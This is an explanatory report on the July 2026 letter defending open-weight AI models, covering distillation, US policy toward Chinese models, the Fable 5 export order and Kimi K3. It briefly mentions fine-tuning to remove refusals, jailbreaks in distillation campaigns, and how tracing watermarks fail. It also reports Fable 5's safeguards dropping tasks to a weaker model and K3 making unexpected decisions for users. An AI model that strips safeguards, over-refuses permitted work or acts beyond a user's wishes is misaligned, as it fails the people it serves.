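# The July 2026 letter by technology companies in defence of open-weight AI models, and the White House's response

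## Open-weight models and distillation explained

On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Palantir, IBM and 20 other organisations published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter asking US policymakers not to restrict open-weight AI models, which anyone can download. The signatories also defended distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. Tom's Hardware noted in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* that, four days before the letter, the press had reported that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. The administration had not announced a ban, and the letter does not mention China.

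### What weights are

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. They start out random, and during training, software repeatedly compares the model's predictions with real text and adjusts each one slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable.

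Weights are useless without the architecture, which specifies the calculation that uses them. Anyone who has both, along with a tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and a program to perform the calculation, can run the model.

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights and a vocabulary of 160,000 tokens, according to its model card, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The model uses only 104 billion of those weights to compute each token, because it routes the token through 16 of its 896 "experts", but a user still has to store all the weights. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, so it would fill a few hard drives at most. Producing the weights is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review written for governments, puts the cost of training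 a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

### Closed, open-weight and open-source models

The press often uses "open-source" for any model that people can download. A stricter usage separates models by what their developers hand over.

The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and customers can only send text to the model and get text back through a service run by the developer or a partner. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, from 2026, is a closed model. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) classifies all tiers of Claude and ChatGPT as closed. Some companies let customers adjust a closed model through the service without giving them the weights. The *International AI Safety Report* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example.

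An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify. One example is Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot put on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, on 27 July 2026, three days after the letter. Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the training data and code, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026) points out that nobody else can rebuild the model from scratch without them.

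An open-source model in the strict sense comes with those missing parts. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Everyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The definition does not require the data itself, because developers cannot lawfully share all of it. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026) reports that this concession remains contested.

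Olmo 3, which the American research institute Ai2 released in November 2025, meets even the stricter standard. According to Interconnects' *Olmo 3*, an account from inside the project, Ai2 published the model's full training data, code, training logs and intermediate checkpoints, which are snapshots of the weights taken during training. InfoQ (2025) reported that Ai2 released all of it under permissive licences. The larger version has 32 billion weights, far fewer than Kimi K3.

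| | Closed | Open-weight | Open-source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Claude Fable 5 | Kimi K3 | Olmo 3 |
| Weights | Stay with the developer | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Code to run the model | Stays with the developer | Downloadable | Downloadable |
| Training code | Stays with the developer | Usually withheld | Downloadable |
| Training data | Withheld | Usually withheld | Full data, or a detailed description |
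| Terms | The service's terms of use | The developer's licence, often with conditions | Free use for any purpose |

Whether a model is open source depends on its licence as well as its files. Under Kimi K3's licence, a company that sells access to hosted models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over any 12 months. That condition alone puts Kimi K3 outside the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source, and Willison credits Moonshot for consistently writing "open weight" instead.

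It is doubtful how far a developer could enforce such terms. Open-source licences rest on copyright, which protects human authorship, and a training run rather than a person produces the weights. No court has settled whether copyright covers weights, though *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) judges it unlikely. Enforcement is also difficult in practice. *Beyond the Binary* cites Meta's open-weight models, which were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes although the licence expressly forbade it.

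### What a user can do with downloaded weights

The most basic use is self-hosting, which means running the model on computers the user owns or rents. Because a self-hosted model needs no connection to its developer, it works offline, the user's prompts and documents stay on those computers, and the developer can't monitor use or switch the model off. In a drone or a car, running the model on board also avoids the delay of sending data to a data centre and back, which Brookings puts at a few tens of milliseconds.

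A model's size limits who can do this. A model with 4 billion weights fits on a single graphics card, while the Kimi K3 listing includes a Dell server with Nvidia's B300 data-centre chips as compatible hardware. Many users of the largest open-weight models therefore rent access from a hosting company, which need not be the developer. On the day Moonshot released the weights, Willison found seven providers offering Kimi K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for model access.

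Users can also fine-tune a model by continuing its training on a much smaller set of their own examples, which adjusts its weights for a particular job. The *International AI Safety Report* mentions legal drafting, medical note-taking and minority languages that large developers serve badly. Fine-tuning can also train a model to stop refusing harmful requests.

Compression makes a model cheaper to run. The most common method is quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits and less precision. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each, but at four bits they need about 1.4 terabytes, which is most of the actual download. Moonshot quantized the model itself and trained it in its later stages to tolerate the loss of precision. Other people can also quantize a model they did not make. Nvidia, for example, published a quantized version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight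 model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A user can also prune a model by deleting weights that contribute little, or merge several models by combining their weights into one set.

Finally, users can share the files, with or without changes. Someone may download a fine-tuned version of a merged model, quantize it and upload the result under a new name, and someone else may then modify that version.

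### Why a release is permanent and hard to trace

A developer that finds a fault in a closed model can withdraw it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then restored the previous version for every customer. It could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month.

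Hosting sites can take a model down, which the *International AI Safety Report* describes as a real obstacle for casual misusers. But people who have already downloaded the model keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. Similarly, a developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. The letter's signatories conceded that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse.

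Tracing is difficult for technical reasons. A developer can mark a model with a watermark, a hidden signal that lets others recognise it. Some watermarks bias the choice of words as the model writes, and a user who controls the software can turn that step off. Others are built into the weights. Casper and colleagues report that quantization, fine-tuning, merging and pruning can each make current watermarks on a model's output undetectable, and that even sturdier kinds remain vulnerable to distillation.

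If a model has no watermark, an investigator can compare its weights with another model's for signs of common descent. This works reasonably well for a single parent and a single child. But a merged model has several parents, and covering a site such as Hugging Face would take millions of pairwise comparisons. A distilled model is harder still to trace, because it learned from the other model's answers and has its own weights, perhaps in a different architecture, so there may be no similarity in the weights to find.

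Research in 2026 has weakened the claim somewhat. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) tests a fingerprint that follows how a model's internal calculation unfolds. The fingerprint stayed similar when the researchers reduced the precision of the weights, and it still linked a merged Japanese model to all three of its parents. *Stemma* (2026) needs only the models' answers. It compares two models' decisions on a fixed set of choices, and it separated related from unrelated models more consistently than earlier methods did. An investigator who has both a suspect model and a likely parent therefore has a fair chance of telling whether the two are related, but nobody can yet find every descendant of a popular release.

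### How distillation works

*KDFP* (2026) traces distillation to Bucilua and colleagues, who in 2006 used a large model to label synthetic data and then trained a small classifier on the labels. In 2015 Hinton and colleagues trained the small model to copy the large model's probabilities instead of its labels. Both approaches are still used with language models, where the model that supplies the outputs is usually called the "teacher" and the one that learns from them the "student".

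The simpler approach needs only text. A developer writes or collects a set of prompts, sends them to the teacher and saves the answers, often discarding the bad ones. The developer then trains a student, normally a model that already has general training, to make the saved answers likely. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (Ishmam and Marino, 2026) did this with models that operate a web browser. It used 4,448 calls to a teacher and kept only the episodes in which the teacher completed its task. Each training run took about an hour on one data-centre chip. The approach is attractive because the student can be faster than the teacher. In this study, the trained 4-billion-weight student took a median of 6.1 seconds per step, compared with 12.8 for the teacher.

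"Making the answers likely" has an exact meaning. Write $x$ for a prompt, $y$ for the teacher's answer, $n$ for its length in tokens, and $q_\theta$ for the probabilities that the student computes with its current weights $\theta$. For each saved answer, training reduces the loss

$$L_{\text{text}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{1}{q_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

where $y_i$ is the answer's $i$-th token and $y_{<i}$ is everything before it. If the student gives the teacher's next word a probability of 0.5, that word adds −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, to the sum. Raise the probability to 0.6 and the contribution falls to 0.51. Training works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and moves to the next batch of answers.

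The other approach has the student match the teacher's whole set of probabilities at each position, including those for words the teacher did not choose. The loss here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$L_{\text{prob}}(\theta) = \sum_i \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<i}) \, \ln \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<i})}{q_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<i})},$$

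where $p_T$ stands for the teacher's probabilities and $v$ runs over the vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has three words, the teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

$$0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.5} + 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.3} + 0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.2} \approx 0.236 - 0.081 - 0.069 \approx 0.085$$

nats, the nat being the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If training moves the student to 0.6, 0.25 and 0.15, the divergence drops to about 0.023. It reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical.

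Both losses push the student towards the teacher's probabilities. If the teacher answered from this same position thousands of times, it would choose the three words in the ratio 7 : 2 : 1, and a student trained on the text would move towards those proportions. In practice, a given position usually comes up only once, so the student sees one word and learns nothing directly about the other two, whereas matching probabilities gives it all three numbers at once.

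An ordinary customer of a closed model does not receive that richer signal. According to Ishmam and Marino, the probability version requires the teacher's full distribution over next tokens and a tokenizer that teacher and student share. The strongest closed models usually provide neither. *SODA* (2026) describes text alone as the practical reality for anyone distilling from GPT-5 or Claude. Anyone running an open-weight model can read every probability, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) makes that ability part of its definition of "open-weight". A company can therefore use the stronger method on Kimi K3 but would ordinarily have only the text method for Claude. The White House's charge that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable, reported in Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, concerns copying of the text kind.

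Text-only distillation has known weaknesses. The student learns the teacher's phrasing along with its decisions, and much of its training goes into the phrasing. It also trains only on situations the teacher encountered, so after a mistake it faces situations it hasn't trained on, and its errors compound over a long task. When Ishmam and Marino kept training a 9-billion-weight student on the same teacher answers, its success rate stayed at about 25%.

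They got better results by letting the student attempt the tasks first. They then showed the teacher 15 failed attempts and had it find the first wrong step in each and rewrite the rest in the student's own style. Across several students, this beat the other training methods they tried by 5.5 to 10.7 percentage points, and the teacher supplied only text. Withholding a model's probabilities therefore makes distillation less efficient but does not prevent it.

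## United States policy on open and Chinese models before July 2026

A year before the letter, the Trump administration made support for open models official policy. Its AI Action Plan of 23 July 2025, archived as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a passage headed "Encourage Open-Source and Open-Weight AI". In it the administration argued that start-ups can build on open models without depending on a closed provider, that many businesses and governments hold data too sensitive to send to one, and that academics need access to weights for rigorous experiments. It also made the strategic argument that the country needed "leading open models founded on American values" because open models could become the global standard in some areas of business and research.

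The administration left the decision to release a model "fundamentally up to the developer" and promised a supportive environment. It recommended modest actions. Agencies were to help create a financial market for computing power so that start-ups and academics would not need long contracts with the largest cloud companies. They were also to widen researchers' access to private computing and models, publish a new research strategy, and bring companies together to help smaller businesses adopt open models.

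The passage on open models proposes no limits on foreign models. Elsewhere in the plan, the administration told CAISI, the Commerce Department centre that tests AI models, to check Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. It also told CAISI to look for backdoors (hidden behaviours that an attacker can trigger) in adversaries' AI systems used in the American economy. Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) called the support for open models unexpected, because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge the US shared.

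### Four measures against Chinese models

Parts of the administration also considered four measures in 2025 to keep Chinese models out of American companies, but other parts stopped them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI*, from July 2026. The article relies on anonymous sources, and neither the White House nor the Commerce Department responded to Axios. It gives each measure only a sentence, so some of what follows about their reach is inferred from the law and from how open-weight models work.

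#### Entity List designations

The Commerce Department considered adding several Chinese AI labs to its Entity List. The list covers organisations that the department's Bureau of Industry and Security reasonably believes are involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved. Exporters need a licence to export, re-export or transfer US-controlled items if a listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary or the end user. The bureau says in its guidance to exporters that it most commonly reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial.

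The regulation governs what people supply to a listed organisation. A company can download a Chinese lab's weights without sending the lab anything, so a listing would not by itself forbid the download or the use of weights the company already had. This is narrower than Axios's account, which said that listing the labs would effectively cut off US access to their technology without a licence.

A listing would matter more to businesses that deal with the lab directly. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), it would burden cloud providers and model platforms with commercial ties to listed labs, since they would have to screen those dealings. A large American host that signed a commercial agreement with Moonshot, as Kimi K3's licence requires, would have to check any software or technical help it gave in return. Some companies would probably drop the models to avoid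 the trouble, which may be what Axios' source meant by "effectively".

This measure went further than Axios' account suggests. On 16 June 2026, Reuters' *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* reported that an interagency committee had approved the Chinese AI company DeepSeek for the list in 2025, along with the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies. The Commerce Department never published the additions. The committee includes officials from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments, and sometimes the Treasury.

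A senior State Department official had told Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to obtain restricted American chips through shell companies in Southeast Asia. The case against the company did not depend on its models being open. The unpublished list also included suspected suppliers of Russian drones and companies that had sold restricted Nvidia chips to Chinese universities.

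Reuters' sources said that Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the bureau, had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 for fear of raising tensions with Beijing. China dominates the supply of rare earth minerals that American manufacturers need. The bureau's public record is consistent with a freeze, as the law firm Miller & Chevalier (2026) counted 82 additions to the list in March 2025, 32 in September, 29 in October and none in the first half of 2026. In September 2025 the bureau had also issued a rule, *Expansion of End-User Controls To Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, that automatically extended the list to any company at least 50 percent owned by listed ones. It suspended the rule in November.

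Axios and Reuters explain the missing listings differently. According to Axios, officials who did not want regulation to stifle innovation killed all four measures, while Reuters' sources pointed to diplomacy. Both motives may have played a part, but Commerce could still publish a listing that had already been approved whenever the administration became willing to displease Beijing.

#### A security advisory

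The National Security Agency and the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cybersecurity policy for the White House, considered issuing an advisory on the threats posed by Chinese AI labs. The advisory would not have been binding, but companies would have been nervous about ignoring it. A bank that did so and then suffered a breach, for example, would struggle to explain itself to customers and regulators. Companies would not have been legally required to delete weights they had already downloaded, though a cautious company might have done so.

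#### Conditions on hosting

The White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. This would have applied to hosts such as the providers that now sell access to Kimi K3. Because the order regulated the hosting service, it could have covered models whose weights a host had already downloaded. It might also have covered companies running a model for their own staff, depending on how the drafters defined hosting, but Axios does not give their wording.

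Hosts would have found the guarantee very hard to give. The administration acknowledged in the Action Plan that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes its behaviour hard to predict. A host can secure its own servers and test a model extensively, but it cannot rule out a backdoor by examining the model's billions of parameters. Many hosts would presumably have stopped offering Chinese models because of the open-ended liability, so the order would have worked much like a ban.

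#### Supply-chain rules

In the summer of 2025, around the time of the Action Plan, Commerce circulated draft rules within the administration that would have used its powers over domestic supply chains against Chinese open models. Axios does not name the legal authority, but the most likely is Executive Order 13873 of 2019, which lets Commerce block or set conditions on transactions in information technology linked to foreign adversaries. The order covers using a product as well as buying it, and it applies to anyone under US jurisdiction.

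Of the four measures, this one could most clearly have applied to weights already on American computers, because Commerce could have prohibited people from running them. However, copies of a released model are hard to trace, and according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, open weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Commerce could have used auditors to enforce a ban at cloud companies and large businesses, but it would have had little chance of finding a model on a private machine.

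### The April memo on distillation

On 23 April 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distil American frontier models. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, the operators allegedly used proxy accounts to avoid detection, and used jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards, to extract the models' capabilities. Such a campaign can involve millions of queries.

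Kratsios argued that distillation lets foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. But he also wrote that models made this way "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). If he was right, benchmark scores could overstate how close a distilled model comes to the original. He added that distillation could remove safeguards.

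The memo committed the administration to share intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies, help them coordinate, develop best practices for defence, and "explore a range of measures" to hold foreign actors accountable. It was a policy statement rather than a binding rule, and it imposed no penalties such as sanctions or Entity List additions (The Next Web, 2026).

The public evidence came mostly from the companies that said they had been copied. Earlier in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had between them accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese lab, MiniMax. Just Security's article supports strong action against the labs but acknowledges that the public record did not show how much any one lab's models depended on distillation. China's foreign ministry called the US claims groundless.

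Catching the campaigns is also difficult. In *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (O'Brien, 2026), Kyle Chan, a Brookings researcher, said that separating unauthorised distillation from ordinary requests would be like "looking for needles in an enormous haystack". Chan thought AI companies could get better at it by sharing information, but according to Just Security, uncertainty about antitrust law was limiting how much they shared.

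Congress was considering stronger measures. The day before the memo, the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act. The bill would give the executive branch 180 days to identify who had carried out extraction campaigns. Officials would then vote on adding those organisations to the Entity List. The bill would also authorise the president to block their property under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the main legal basis for US economic sanctions.

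Blocking sanctions would affect American users of open models far more than a listing would. Just Security expects them to disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and to raise "hard questions" for companies that have built products on Chinese weights. Anysphere, the San Francisco maker of the coding tool Cursor, had acknowledged basing its latest product on a Moonshot model. But the bill left the sanctions to the president's discretion and still had to pass both chambers. Chan doubted that Trump would want to upset Xi Jinping before a visit to Beijing planned for mid-May.

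### Government testing and the Fable 5 order

Meanwhile, the administration was becoming more worried about American models. On his first day in office, Trump had rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, which had asked developers to evaluate the safety of their models. Then Anthropic built Mythos, a model so good at finding software vulnerabilities that the company withheld it from the public. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon matched it.

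Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* describes a change of direction in May 2026, when the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test powerful models. The White House was also weighing an executive order to give the government a formal role in vetting new models before release. Some officials wanted the government to see models first but not have the power to block them. The order Trump issued on 2 June set up a voluntary arrangement, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

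Ten days later, at 5:21 pm on 12 June, the government used compulsory powers to order Anthropic to suspend access to two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national, including those in the United States and on its own staff. Anthropic described the order the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at such short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

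Other evidence confirms that the order existed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official told Bloomberg that Commerce had sent it. On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" from the controls on Mythos 5. He withdrew the order in a letter of 30 June, telling Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the letter.

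Anthropic and the government disagreed about whether the danger justified the order. Anthropic said the government had given only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It said the demonstration it reviewed had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, which other public models could also find. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that a senior official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release. The government did not publish its technical case when it issued the order, so outsiders could not judge it.

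Commerce had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for certain exports. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to restrict chip sales to China, but never one this broad. According to Mayer Brown, it was also new for Commerce to treat the model itself as a controlled item and remote use of the model as an export. The department had taken the opposite view of remote access to software in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that it lacked that power. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order.

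The episode concerned closed models, so it is not direct evidence of a plan to restrict open ones. But Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reasonably cited it as a reason to take that possibility seriously. The government had shown that it would use an unpublished letter to take an American model off the market within hours, on evidence that the developer disputed.

Such a letter would put the developer of an open-weight model in a worse position than Anthropic's. If the letter came after release, the developer could not comply, because people abroad would already have the files. If it came before release, a licence requirement covering every foreign national would in practice forbid publication. There was some precedent against treating open models this way. The Biden administration's 2025 export rule covered the weights of powerful models but exempted those anyone could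 download, as Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* explains. The Trump administration had declined to enforce even that rule.

The order may also have made open models more attractive abroad, because a foreign company that had lost Fable 5 overnight might want a model that Washington could not switch off. At a panel reported in Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*, the former Commerce official Saif Khan predicted that much of the world would now prefer Chinese open-weight models to American frontier models, "at least on the margin".

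### The change of staff

By the time of the Fable 5 order, the officials who had done most to keep the administration's AI policy permissive were leaving. David Sacks, a technology investor and Trump's former AI adviser, had moved to an outside advisory council earlier in the year. Sriram Krishnan, the senior White House adviser on AI and a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, announced on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month. He gave no reason, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026).

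Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) describes which officials gained influence. Lutnick had signed the Fable 5 order and was discussing access to advanced models with other governments at the G7 summit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had received Amazon's complaint about the safety of Anthropic's models and persuaded Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, that Mythos could endanger the financial system. Bessent was also at odds with Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who thought the Treasury had become too involved. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council remained the main ally of Sacks and Krishnan inside the White House.

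In its July account of the four measures, Axios linked Krishnan's departure to the growing influence of national security hawks. The timing fits, but not all the newly influential officials were hawks on China. Sources described Bessent as a moderate in the dispute with Anthropic, and Lutnick's department was still holding up the DeepSeek listing. The loss of some of the measures' most committed opponents was a clearer change. It came shortly before the launch of Kimi K3 in mid-July, which gave supporters a reason to revive the measures.

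## Kimi K3 and the renewed push for restrictions, 16 to 22 July

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. The company conceded in its launch post that the model's overall performance "still trails" that of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the leading closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But K3 came closer to the frontier than any open-weight model had in two years, and American companies were already sending a lot of work to Chinese models.

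### How K3 works

K3 passes each token through 93 layers. In each layer, attention lets the token draw on earlier tokens, and then a feed-forward network processes each token separately. Many models have one large feed-forward network per layer, which every token uses. In 92 of K3's layers, Moonshot instead used a design called a mixture of experts, with 896 small networks, the "experts", and a router that picks 16 of them for each token. The division of labour among the experts develops during training, and nobody assigns them subjects such as law or chemistry.

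The router is a small set of trained weights. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*, which summarises the published configuration, it scores the experts for the current token, and the model rescales the scores of the chosen 16 so that they add up to one. Two further "shared" experts process every token. Roughly, then, if $x$ is the token's internal representation, $T$ the set of 16 chosen experts, $s_i$ the score of expert $i$ and $E_i(x)$ its output, the layer computes

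$$y = \sum_{i \in T} \frac{s_i}{\sum_{j \in T} s_j}\, E_i(x) + S_1(x) + S_2(x),$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the shared experts. If the router picked only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their outputs would count for 60 and 40 percent of the first term.

Almost all of K3's weights are in its experts. The dimensions in the model card imply that each expert has about 33 million weights, so the 896 experts in each of 92 layers have about 2.7 trillion of the model's 2.8 trillion weights. For each token, K3 chooses 16 of these experts per layer, which together have only about 49 billion weights. The rest of the 104 billion weights it uses per token are in attention, the shared experts and other parts that every token passes through.

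K3 therefore needs about as much calculation per token as an ordinary model with 104 billion weights. But all its weights must stay in fast memory, because the next token may use different experts. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 linked AI chips, which few start-ups own.

The model can take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, enough for several long novels or a large body of code. Ordinary attention compares each new token with every earlier one, which takes a lot of computation at that length. To reduce this work, 69 of K3's layers use a method that updates a fixed-size summary as the model reads, and only the other 24 look back at all the earlier tokens. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the summary method cut memory use by up to 75 percent in an earlier Moonshot model. Moonshot says that its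 design changes, together with better training methods and data, made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as its predecessor, Kimi K2.

### Price

Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens. Input that the service had recently processed, such as a program that a coding tool resends with each request, cost $0.30 per million tokens. Moonshot says more than 90 percent of input in coding work qualifies for this discount, which would bring the average input price for that work below $0.60.

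K3 was expensive for a Chinese model. Tom's Hardware gives an output price of $0.87 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and $50 for Fable 5. Prices per token can mislead, since some models use far more tokens than others for the same task. In tests by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models, K3 cost $0.95 per task. That was about a third of Fable 5's $2.75 but only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol's $1.04, and twice the $0.47 for GLM-5.2, the previous leader among open-weight models.

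### How K3 compared with closed models

The most useful outside comparison is an Artificial Analysis index that combines nine evaluations of economically useful work. K3 scored 57, three points behind Fable 5 and two behind Sol, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. K3 also debuted in first place on Code Arena, where developers choose between two models' attempts at the same web page, though that ranking was preliminary.

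In its model card, Moonshot AI published some scores from tests it ran itself and others that it copied from outside testers.

| Test | Who ran it | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | 57 | 60 | 59 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, chess-style rating) | Artificial Analysis | 1,686 | 1,747 | 1,736 |
| Finance Agent v2 | Vals AI | 54.4 | 56.3 | 53.8 |
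| Legal Research Bench | Vals AI | 44.2 | 49.5 | 48.1 |
| SWE-Marathon (long software tasks) | Moonshot | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| Kimi Code Bench 2.0 | Moonshot | 72.9 | 76.9 | 64.8 |
| OfficeQA Pro | Moonshot | 63.3 | 69.9 | 63.2 |
| SpreadsheetBench 2 | Moonshot | 34.8 | 34.7 | 32.4 |

K3 beat Sol on all four Moonshot tests in the table. Its lead over Fable 5 on SWE-Marathon is doubtful because Fable 5 "hit fallbacks" on 35 percent of the tasks, which apparently means its safeguards handed them to a weaker model. Moonshot disclosed the fallbacks and acknowledged that they may have lowered Fable 5's score.

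The card also lists ten tests whose scores all came from outside Moonshot. K3 beat Sol on seven of them and Fable 5 on three. These results support Moonshot's claim that K3 belonged near the top, but the index is more reliable because Moonshot chose which tests to list. K3 scored 23.4 on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, below Fable 5 at 28.6 and Sol at 32.3. Moonshot also acknowledged a "noticeable gap in user experience" and warned that K3 sometimes made unexpected decisions on a user's behalf.

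### When the weights came out

Nobody outside Moonshot could download K3 during the week in which Washington began to argue about it. The model's Hugging Face page still showed a countdown on about 25 July. hfviewer's *Kimi K3, previewed* (2026) gives the announced release time as midnight UTC at the start of 27 July, which was the evening of 26 July in Washington. The time difference probably explains why *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) dates the release to the 26th. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, linked to the files on the 27th.

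Until then, Moonshot offered K3 only through its own apps and API. American companies trying it had to send their prompts to a Chinese company, so the usual defence of open-weight models, that users can run them without sending data to the developer, did not yet apply.

### Why investors and officials were alarmed

K3's launch briefly unsettled AI and chip stocks, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026), much as DeepSeek's had the year before. Developers of closed models have to recover their training costs from customers, which becomes harder when other companies can sell access to a model that is nearly as good. Three days after the K3 announcement, Alibaba, which has invested in Moonshot, previewed a model with 2.4 trillion weights and promised to release the weights too.

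Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Fable and of training K3 on Nvidia servers that it was not allowed to have, and Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions. Americans' growing use of Chinese models made the matter both more urgent and harder to deal with.

Most of the figures on that use come from OpenRouter, the marketplace for model access, and count tokens processed for American companies. A CNBC investigation of 7 July, reported by Park in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token*, found that Chinese models' share was 4.5 percent in the first half of 2025. It had stayed above 30 percent every week since early February 2026 and peaked at 46 percent. Later reports gave higher figures, with Fortune (2026) putting the share at 58 percent in mid-July and eWeek citing an estimate of 63 percent for the first week of that month. These reports may have counted tokens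 differently, which could explain part of the jump from 46 percent, but they all show steep growth.

American companies adopted Chinese models largely because of price. Lindy, a start-up that makes an AI assistant, said that moving from Anthropic's models to DeepSeek cut its costs of running models by 90 percent. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said the company had nearly halved its AI spending with the help of GLM-5.2 and Kimi while using more tokens. Airbnb relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. WNYC's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* reported that many American users reached these models through hosting companies that keep the data in the United States.

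However, OpenRouter's customers are not typical of American businesses. People who use a marketplace to compare models are likely to care about price, and a company may send millions of routine requests to a cheap model while spending most of its budget on Claude. Ramp tracks its customers' spending, and according to Fortune (2026), only 6.1 percent of the businesses in Ramp's data that paid for AI in July paid a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 percent in January. Anthropic and OpenAI still dominated. Neither source covers companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. By July, Chinese models had probably taken over a large share of high-volume, price-sensitive work, but they probably did not account for most of American companies' spending on AI.

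OpenRouter's worldwide figures have since moved further in the same direction. Chu (2026), in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, reported that Chinese models processed 86.7 trillion tokens in the week of 5 to 11 October, while American models processed 19 trillion.
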